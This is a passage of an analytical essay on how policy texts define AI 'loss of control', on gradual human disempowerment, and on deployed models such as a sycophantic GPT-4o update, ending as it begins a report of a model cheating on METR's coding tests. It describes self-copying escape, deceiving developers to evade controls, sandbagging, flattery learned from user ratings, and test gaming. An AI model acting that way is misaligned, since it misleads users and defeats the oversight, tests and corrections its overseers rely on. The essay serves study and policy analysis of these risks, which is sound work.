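The section on human autonomy is mostly about individuals. It covers critical thinking, emotional dependence on chatbots, mental health and sycophancy, which is an AI's tendency to give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. Some of its evidence bears directly on the ministry. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. The section mentions the ministry's own problem only under gaps in the evidence, in an argument that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. It calls the wider consequences highly speculative and says that nobody yet has good methods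 for detecting them.

Moving a subject to another section is not the same as overlooking it, but it does affect the remedies. The section on loss of control mainly lists techniques for inspecting, training and monitoring models. Teaching people to use AI well appears in the section on autonomy, as do "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. The ministry needs these drills, but an official who looked under "loss of control" for advice would not find them.

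### Does "reliably direct" cover the adviser?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio chaired one of their working groups. In the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, loss of control covers the dangers that come from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An engineering analysis, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), quotes this definition alongside the one from the 2025 international report as a view among AI safety practitioners. The report's definition applies when nobody has a clear way to regain control, whereas the Code's applies when control has become unreliable in any one of its three respects.

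On a literal reading, the Code covers the adviser. The adviser's operators can modify it and shut it down, but they cannot reliably direct it, because it does not always recommend the pension that serves the customer best. The Code also lists misalignment with human intent or values first among the possible sources of loss of control.

This reading is open to doubt, first because the word "losing" implies an ability that people once had, and the adviser's operators may never have had it. Second, the Code's recitals tell companies to interpret any unclear part of the list of risks in light of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. An adviser with ten million users a month could probably meet the last two tests. The first is harder to meet,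 because a much weaker model can also flatter customers. British officials observed that larger models echo their users more, which gives some reason to think the slant grows with capability, but is far from showing that the slant is specific to the most advanced models.

If "reliably direct" does cover the adviser, it covers nearly every chatbot too, since no developer can get a language model to follow its instructions every time. Each company would then have some loss of control in every product, and would have to judge whether the risk is acceptable based on how large the slant is, how many people it reaches and how easily the company could undo it. Critics of the rogue-AI picture might welcome this, because somebody would have to measure the slant. But "loss of control" would no longer refer specifically to emergencies, and staff who should be watching for an escape might spend their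 time checking for flattery. Anyone who defends the phrase by saying that it already covers quiet misalignment has to accept this drawback.

The adviser might also fall under a separate risk in the Code, harmful manipulation. The drafters described it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or "personalised targeting", aimed at large groups of people or important decision-makers. They were especially concerned about influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The adviser reaches a large population, and its customers cannot detect the slant. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest an aim, and the adviser has none. A company that read both definitions strictly could exclude the adviser from both.

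The ministry is a harder case under the Code, because the definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The company that supplies the model can still direct, modify and shut it down, but the officials who use it can no longer judge its rulings and so, in practice, can't direct it. The safety chapter applies to companies that provide models and not to the systems that others build with them, although companies must consider how customers are likely to use a model. The Code also lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company could therefore include the ministry in its assessment, but the text doesn't clearly require this.

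### Two American texts

American legislators produced one narrow text and one broad one in September 2025. California's SB 53, which the governor signed into law, requires developers of the most advanced models to manage and report certain dangers. It mentions loss of control without defining it. The law centers on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident involving a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. One such incident is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The escaping agent meets this condition if it could do that much harm, but the adviser and the ministry's systems do not, because they don't evade anyone's control.

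Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the broad text, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its definition of loss of control includes subverting oversight or shutdown, but also disobeying instructions, going beyond the intended scope, pursuing goals the designers did not intend, and a catch-all for harmful, unpredictable behaviour. The adviser falls under several of these, but the ministry may not, because its systems do what officials have asked and stay within the scope that officials keep widening.

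| Text | Operative wording | Escaping agent | Slanted adviser | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government discussion paper, 2023 | People "hand over control of important decisions"; AI systems "actively seek" influence | Yes | Partly, as an early stage of the handover | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes, unless people can recover the copy | No | Yes, as passive loss of control, with little analysis |
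| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "either extremely costly or impossible" to regain control | Yes, unless people can recover the copy cheaply | No, treated as reliability or autonomy | Fits the wording, but a footnote moves it elsewhere |
| EU Code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, 2025 | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | Yes | Yes on a literal reading | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A model that evades its developer's or user's control, with catastrophic harm | Only if the harm could be catastrophic | No | No |
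| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | A list from subverting shutdown to harmful unpredictability | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

The table gives the second premise only limited support. Only SB 53 explicitly requires a rebellion, because its writers chose the word "evading". Three of the texts plainly or probably cover the adviser. Two plainly cover the ministry, including the first text that any government published. Severity requirements also cause some of the narrowing that critics attribute to the image of the rogue machine. The 2026 report and SB 53 exclude the quiet cases, but they would also exclude an escape that the developer reversed within an hour, even though that is a clear case of a rogue AI.

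The image of a rogue AI influences what the writers study more than how they define their terms. The 2025 report has a broad opening and a narrow chapter. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar division in its chapter on risk assessment, which puts "Loss-of-control risk assessment" and the assessment of downstream impacts under separate headings. The ministry would fit more naturally under downstream impacts, and researchers who specialise in one area may never read about the other.

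### What companies have to test

Most of these texts create no duties. The British paper was for discussion, the Bletchley governments resolved to cooperate, and the Australian Government notes that the 2026 international report makes no specific policy recommendations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but it has not been enacted. That leaves the EU Code and SB 53.

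CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company that signs the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, evaluates its model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the EU market.

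The evaluation standards are demanding. Testers have to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they should normally have at least 20 business days. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators. But the company defines its own risk tiers, the levels at which it must act, and writes its own scenarios. Under SB 53, the developer likewise publishes a framework with thresholds it has chosen.

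So a test for the adviser's slant depends on somebody at the company thinking of it. The Code would allow such a test, because its evaluations can cover a model's propensities and effects as well as its capabilities. Evaluators could give the model 10,000 invented customers, work out the best pension for each and count how often the model recommends something worse but more pleasant. If the slant affected one recommendation in a hundred, they would find about 100 cases. That pattern is easy to see if they know what to look for and can reliably judge which pension is best.

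The established tests for loss of control measure capabilities that an AI pension adviser with a slant does not need. Before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI tested them, or had others test them, for all ten capabilities in the 2025 international report. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models in 2025 on the steps a model would need to copy itself. Both were good at obtaining computing power and less consistent at the other steps. An adviser that cannot copy itself would do badly on these tests and look safe. Persuasion is among the ten capabilities, but a persuasion test measures how well a model can change people's minds, and a slanted adviser needs only ordinary customers who already trust it.

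Testing the model alone would not reveal the ministry's problem, because the problem is in the staff. Suppose officials overturned 40 of every 1,000 rulings when the system was new and now overturn one. The system might have improved, or the officials might no longer be able to spot its mistakes. The ministry could find out which with a reliance drill, in which it slips 50 deliberately wrong rulings into the queue and counts how many the officials catch. Neither the Code nor SB 53 calls for such a drill, since both place their duties on the model's developer and the drill has to take place at the customer's offices.

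### What companies have to report

The Code's reporting rules do not treat loss of control as an incident in itself. They classify incidents by the harm, and a company's deadline depends on which harm its model helped to cause:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies out its own weights
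- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The escaping agent comes under the five-day rule even if it does no further damage. The adviser could come under the fifteen-day rule if its customers' losses amounted to serious harm to property. But the deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, and no customer can point to a wrong answer. The first report must also give, as best the company can, the incident's start and end dates and the identity of its victims. These details are much harder to give for a slant that was there from the first day than for a break-in.

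The Code does provide one way to detect the adviser. Companies have to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases as well as in their own records. If an economist published an audit of the adviser, the company could not easily claim ignorance. This gives some support to those who trust audits and complaints to catch quiet misalignment, although an outsider has to do the audit first.

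SB 53 is stricter about the kind of harm. Developers must report a loss of control to the state within 15 days if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These categories don't cover an AI adviser that costs people money without injuring anyone. If each altered pension decision cost a customer $1,000, then 100,000 decisions a month would cost customers $1.2 billion a year, which is above the statute's billion-dollar line. But the statute counts damage from a single incident, and this loss would come from 1.2 million separate decisions. A lawyer might argue that one persistent slant is a single incident, but that would stretch the meaning of the word, and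 the model still would not have evaded anyone's control.

It is unclear whether anything has happened at the ministry that a company could report. A wrongful refusal of benefits might breach fundamental-rights law and trigger the Code's fifteen-day rule if someone discovered it, but neither text treats the officials' inability to discover it as an incident. The senators' bill might come closer to covering this, since it counts a significant erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident separate from loss of control, but someone would still have to notice the erosion.

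The AI Act covers cases like the ministry's in its rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the duties that the Code covers. These rules include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Once they apply, the system's overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the public authority must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The competence requirement bears directly on the ministry's failure to replace the staff who retired. An inspector could enforce it while the ministry still had people able to check a ruling, without invoking "loss of control".

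## 2024–2026: Losing influence by handing decisions over

The AI Act's requirement for competent overseers would help the ministry only as long as its government wanted officials who could overrule AI systems. Starting in 2024, several writers asked why a government would keep wanting them once it no longer depended on the people it governed.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's factories and power stations to pursue some trivial goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She thought most discussion had focused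 on the decisive kind, though she noted that a growing number of scholars did not share that focus.

### How small harms combine

Kasirzadeh took her model from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce results that none of them would produce alone. In her model, a fault starts in one place, as when one program passes bad data to others, and spreads along the connections. Feedback then amplifies it, because other systems build on the faulty output and pass back something worse. Finally, the growing fault pushes the whole network past a threshold, and the network changes abruptly.

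Her illustration, set in 2040, is named "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, AI systems have filled public debate with convincing fakes. Criminals break into homes through networked refrigerators and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Democratic governments watch their citizens much as authoritarian ones do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable financial markets collapse, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into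 larger wars.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and each year harms reduce that capacity by one point while repairs restore half a point. After twelve years the capacity is 4, and a shock of size 5, which the society could once have survived, destroys it. If repairs restored the full point each year, the capacity would still be 10. The argument therefore depends on harms outpacing repairs. Kasirzadeh expected accumulating harms to weaken society's ability to correct itself, but left testing this to later simulations.

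She considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that a global collapse would be permanent, since societies survived it.

Much of the damage in the 2040 story comes from criminals, bioterrorists and governments who use AI as they intend. The story is therefore a poor example of misalignment, though it does show a catastrophe that the rogue-AI picture leaves out. Her remedies also differ from the usual ones. For decisive risks, she wanted central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wanted a network of watchdogs in different sectors that share data, as financial regulators do to track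 threats to the whole banking system.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which institutions keep working, sometimes better than ever, while people lose their influence over them. In Kasirzadeh's story, by contrast, anyone can see that things are breaking down.

Kulveit and colleagues applied the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People bring this about partly through acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues thought it mattered more that institutions need people to do the work, spend the money, obey the law and fight the wars. An institution that neglects people too badly loses the cooperation it depends on. We hardly notice this dependence because no institution has ever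 been able to do without people.

Their first case is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI does the work instead, by default the money stops flowing to workers. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose to faster rivals. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes it more necessary to replace people once AI has those skills.

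Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide less and less, much as Christiano had described in his reply to Hanson. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

They described culture as a contest between ideas and practices that spread from mind to mind. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. That limit goes away if AI systems can create, spread and consume culture themselves. Their early example was Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out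 similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily.

### A government that no longer needs its citizens

The state is the easiest case to follow. In an invented country, the government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on workers and their spending. If a tenth of the workers emigrate or stop work for a year, the government loses about 8 billion, so it has reason to listen to them. Twenty years later, AI firms do most of the work and pay 95 billion of the 100 billion, so the government loses only half a billion if a tenth of the workers do the same.

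The security forces have changed as well. A government that depends on human police and soldiers cannot treat the public too badly, because they come from that public and may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Machines do neither, and they can help the government predict a protest and stop it before it starts. Elections still take place, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing law says. AI systems also draft the laws, which become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

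Nobody in this country has seized power, and Kulveit and colleagues accepted that crime and petty corruption might fall. But the government now faces few consequences for taking rights away, and citizens have lost their usual ways of imposing them.

Kulveit and colleagues supported this with research on rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The pattern has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* otherwise agreed emphatically with the paper, also doubted that taxation mattered so much. He thought ordinary people's leverage came mainly from their ability to rebel or to stop doing the work.

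A reader of one of Kulveit's later essays asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another reader answered that working people care about relatives who do not work. If that is the reason, it offers limited reassurance, because pensioners are safe partly because their working children have leverage, which the children would lose in a fully automated economy.

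Kulveit and colleagues argued that relying on one institution to correct another that has stopped serving people moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state while the state stops depending on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can read. Giving voters more power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whatever a culture shaped by AI persuades voters to want.

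The paper's remedies include progressive taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that argue for individual people. Its writers expected limits on AI to work only temporarily, because companies and countries gain more by evading the rules as they become more expensive to follow. They conceded that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. One reader of Mowshowitz's review found the argument convincing and asked what a regular person should do about it.

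### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues argued that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because society could drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". David Duvenaud, a co-author, discussed the paper in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, which was introduced with the claim that people will lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

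Mowshowitz described how obedient AIs could have this effect. He imagined a world in which everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its owner. Companies drop human approvals to keep up with their rivals, as the boards did in Critch's story, and individuals and governments face the same choice. Every AI still pursues the goal its owner gave it, and none has revolted or conspired, but the owners have stopped making decisions.

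The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced and asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against people, since Chinese and American systems seemed unlikely to cooperate much, and he expected checks and balances to last. Mowshowitz replied that the paper never relied on collusion. He argued that competition between AI systems makes matters worse, because people would have to cooperate with each other to resist it, and that it would protect people no more than rivalry among humans protects monkeys.

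In August 2025 a critic posted *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that make a stronger case for alignment. The critic agreed that most people could lose their influence, but asked how this would happen to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where things are heading. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation is easier to sustain. The critic could not see what would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the laboratories compete until they had lost everything. In the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates fought, then take control of the winnings.

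Christiano had put much the same question to Critch in 2021, asking why an honest AI chief executive would not warn its board. Kulveit had already given a partial answer in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025). He denied that the smartest AI would faithfully represent "you, personally". By the time powerful companies and governments build it, he argued, weaker AI will have changed what those institutions want, so the important question is whom the AI is aligned to. This helps explain how ordinary citizens could lose control, since an institution's AI may well ignore their interests. It does much less to explain how the people at the top would.

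A commenter on the essay tried to fill the gap. The commenter thought that people who win a ruthless competition usually lose sight of why they wanted to win, and imagined a future in which a handful of humans survive, most of them permanently drugged, while one has given up nearly every preference except growth. But one person is still in charge in this story, so it is closer to a dictatorship than to humanity's disempowerment.

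The critic thought that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI were about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That ratio is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound within its limits. If AI reliably served its owners' interests and warned them of danger, the owners would probably keep their power, but most of humanity would still have lost its influence. That would be a political failure, with some people holding power over the rest, rather than misalignment.

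The critic's best reconstruction of the paper's argument reintroduced misalignment. In this version, about twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. The systems do not seek power, but they flatter people and play down long-term dangers, because those products sell. Some customers want truthful AI. Others take its warnings as an attack on their status and choose beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Cautious people start fewer AI companies, so they control less of the economy each year. The problem resembles that of the pension adviser, but on the scale of a civilisation, and the critic found the argument more convincing than expected.

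The critic doubted, however, that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of superhuman systems would be working on alignment throughout those years. If they were fairly well aligned, each generation would do better work on the problem than the last. If they were badly misaligned, they would sabotage the work, leading to the familiar scenario of AI seeking power. The critic allowed for an exception in which people solve the technical problem but choose not to make AI truthful. Companies would have a reason to make that choice if customers preferred flattery.

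### Owners and voters

People who own capital and can vote seem well placed to stop the process, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case for this view. Workers may lose their wages, but if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because AI workers are easy to copy. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them. For example, if people's capital brings in 40% of all income and AI systems earn the other 60%, a 50% tax on AI wages, paid out to people, would leave people with 70%. People with money would still decide what culture to buy, and seeing those whom AI had exploited do badly would discourage others from imitating them.

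Another point in the reply's favor is that a gradual process gives people years to study it and respond with the help of AI, whereas a takeover may give no warning. In the extreme case, where everyone is losing everything, they all have a reason to act.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay strengthened its argument about ownership. The commenter expected that no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it was fairly confident they were aligned, and that employers would also oppose such rights because they would make AI more expensive.

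Kulveit compared replies of this kind to a shell game. When he explained how people might lose economic power, his listeners said that the state would redistribute income. When he explained how the state might stop needing people, they said that culture and democracy would restrain it. When he turned to culture, they pointed to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the same cause weakens all three institutions at once. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. If one failure raises the chance of each further failure to 80%, all three fail together about 13% of the time.

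His complaint works well against somebody who names a different safeguard each time. The critic's position is harder to dismiss because it relies on aligned AI, human wealth and formal political power together, and aligned AI does not obviously become a weaker safeguard as people become less useful. The critic agreed that without aligned AI, the other two look much less reliable.

Richard Ngo's March 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* is about economics in general and never mentions gradual disempowerment, but it suggests why wealth might be a poor defence. Ngo used "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others are working against you. He wrote that economists usually ask what is rational at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who executes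 a few people can control everyone else's everyday behaviour. Free trade made America richer, but it moved so much manufacturing abroad that most US military supply chains now depend on Chinese production.

Ngo also observed that property rests on a legal system that will punish theft even when the punishment costs more than the theft. A shareholder in an automated economy depends on that commitment. She might receive dividends for decades, but if machines do the policing and those who command them gain nothing by protecting her, she could do little about somebody cancelling her shares. A voter would be in the same position if nobody had to respect the vote. Ngo conceded that economic thinkers had forecast the spread of AI and the scale of investment in it well, and he suggested that economic forces may matter more in the short run and political ones over longer periods.

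The English landed aristocracy, which Kulveit and colleagues mentioned in passing, lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a very strong position. So owning capital does not guarantee keeping power while an economy grows fast. But the aristocrats lost to other people, which fits the critic's prediction that power will be concentrated better than the prediction that everyone will lose it.

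The process may also be less gradual than its name implies. Mowshowitz reported an estimate of five to ten years and thought the point of no return could come sooner. He quoted a researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away, but that an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological manipulation was only one to five years away. On that timetable, people might have to act before they had suffered much harm, perhaps with only one election to do so. Mowshowitz also asked how people who could not agree to pause AI development would agree to restrain its use, which is a much larger task.

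They also disagree about values. The critic thought that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake. Kulveit was uneasy with keeping humans in control by having them do exactly what AI tells them, although he called that a strawman of the other side and admitted that better thinking might solve the problem. Someone who cares only about how well people live could accept a wise machine government, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would still object to it, however wise it was.

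### Loss of control, or an alternative to it?

Kulveit and colleagues presented their account as a kind of loss of control, but as an alternative to the rogue-AI picture. They wrote that the usual scenarios involve "a relatively sudden loss of human control to AIs", while their own subject was "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization". They later distinguished it from "misaligned AI systems breaking free from human control". In their account, people lose control of the society that uses the machines, rather than of the machines themselves. This is close to the passive loss of control in the 2025 international report, and closer still to the definition that Chin and colleagues later proposed.

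Others used the term the same way. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* says that people can "lose control of their own civilization" without a rogue superintelligence conquering them. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, used the language of uncontrollable machines only for the decisive route and described the accumulative one in terms of collapse. The critic of August 2025 considered gradual disempowerment a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power, but not an important risk of its own.

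Several of these writers thought the familiar picture of AI risk had drawn attention away from their subject. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho opened *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) by complaining that "fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots" had overshadowed political and economic dangers. Kulveit reported that intelligent listeners who could follow his argument would suddenly switch to more familiar AI risks, or treat the argument as a retelling of Christiano's story. He suspected that careers and research funding had formed around particular ways of thinking about AI risk, and that laboratories had little reason to ask where AI development would lead even if everything worked.

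This account comes from people whose work others were ignoring, and Kulveit ended by saying that he did not know what was going on. His readers offered a more ordinary explanation, that people hear a short summary, find it implausible and have too much else to read. One had read the executive summary, judged the scenario unlikely and stopped there. The neglect was also far from total, since the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper that year.

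Cowen's question about whether humans were ever in control is also a problem for the definition. Commenting on GideonF's post *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), Davidmanheim similarly argued that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, and that this control is "poorly defined". Mowshowitz replied to Cowen that no single body had ever been in charge, but that human preferences, unequally weighted, had shaped most outcomes. That answer is clear enough to debate, but the influence it describes is hard to measure.

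### What anyone has measured

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not measure the process it describes. If anything, its wage figure is evidence against that process having begun, since a wage share that has held at about 60% for a century gives no sign that machines had started to displace people from the economy by the time of writing. Kulveit and colleagues used the figure to describe what people stand to lose.

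Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking quantities such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. None of these quantities measures lost influence. One company might let AI make 90% of its decisions and still be able to reverse any of them within a day, while another might delegate only 10% but no longer have anyone who understands those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty by listing as an open question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

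The evidence that individuals check less and lose skills is better, and it includes the studies of doctors and of wrong AI suggestions in the 2026 international report. These results support the first steps at the ministry, where officials stop checking and then forget how. They do not show that a government becomes less responsive once it can manage without its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues supported that step only with historical examples, mainly rentier states.

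The available probability estimates are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quoted Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands the Earth over to AI and goes extinct as a result, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. In 2021, Critch had estimated at least a 10% chance of a similar outcome over the whole century.

A more direct test would track how institutions respond to people. Researchers could record how often a benefits agency changes a policy after a wave of complaints, or how often a legislature acts on a large shift in public opinion, and compare institutions that have automated heavily with similar ones that have not. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the automated institutions should become less responsive, even while their error rates and costs fall. If the critic is right, responsiveness should decline mainly where the AI misleads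 its users or a few people have taken over the institution.

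## 2025–2026: Misaligned systems that stay in use

A society's loss of influence is hard to measure, but people can test a single AI system directly. From 2025, testers and companies described several models that behaved in ways their developers did not intend while remaining under the developers' control. These cases are the best available evidence about quiet misalignment and also show how people notice it.

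### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

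OpenAI updates a model by first training it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This often helps, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update also included other changes, such as better use of the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

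Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests of coding, mathematics and conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned the harm a malicious user might do. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work was part of the release process. OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and decided to release the model.

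One weakness of the trial with users was that OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of data had just taught the model to please people, so the model would naturally do well. Christiano's police force has the same problem when it rewards its software for a lower crime figure and then cites that figure as proof that the software works.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the model did nothing to prevent any of these steps.

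The episode supports the critics' claim that misaligned behaviour can get through tests designed for other dangers, but it gives much less support to their claim about the cause. OpenAI's blocking tests were mostly about human misuse, and customers' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. A company whose staff had never heard of rogue AI would have faced the same temptation to put customers' approval first.

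### What it takes to audit the adviser

People noticed the change in ChatGPT partly because it was abrupt, so they could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before. A small slant doesn't produce such a clear contrast. Suppose a smaller version of the pension adviser makes a million recommendations a month, and an update raises the share of bad ones from 3% to 4%. That is 10,000 more bad recommendations a month from a system that has not escaped and can still be switched off.

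Complaints are unlikely to reveal the change. Of the 40,000 customers who now get bad advice each month, 30,000 would have got it from the old version too. If a customer discovers that she has the wrong pension, the chance that the update caused the mistake is therefore only about one in four, and her lawyer would struggle to prove that it did.

An auditor could settle the matter by taking a random sample of decisions from before the update and another from after it, and asking experts to judge each one. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

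n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With rates of 0.03 and 0.04, the square bracket comes to 0.0675 and the squared difference to 0.0001, so the auditor needs about 5,300 cases per group.

If an expert needs half an hour for each case, the two groups together would take one person about three years. A large pension company could afford that, but it would need some reason to begin. A smaller audit would probably mislead it. With 500 cases per group, the auditor would expect 15 bad recommendations before the update and 20 after it, and would have only about a one in seven chance of a statistically significant result. Large faults take far fewer cases to find. If the error rate had jumped from 3% to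 13%, about 110 cases per group would have been enough.

These figures assume that the experts recognise every bad recommendation. If they recognise only half, the rates will look like 1.5% and 2%, and the auditor will need about 10,800 cases per group. If the experts overlook exactly the recommendations that sound reassuring, because they are reassured too, no sample will be large enough. The auditor also needs a sound baseline. If an adviser has been slanted since its first day, there is no better earlier version to compare it with, so somebody would have to compare it with human advisers or an independent calculation of the best pension.

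### Cheating on the tests

Sometimes a model's misbehaviour makes its ability hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

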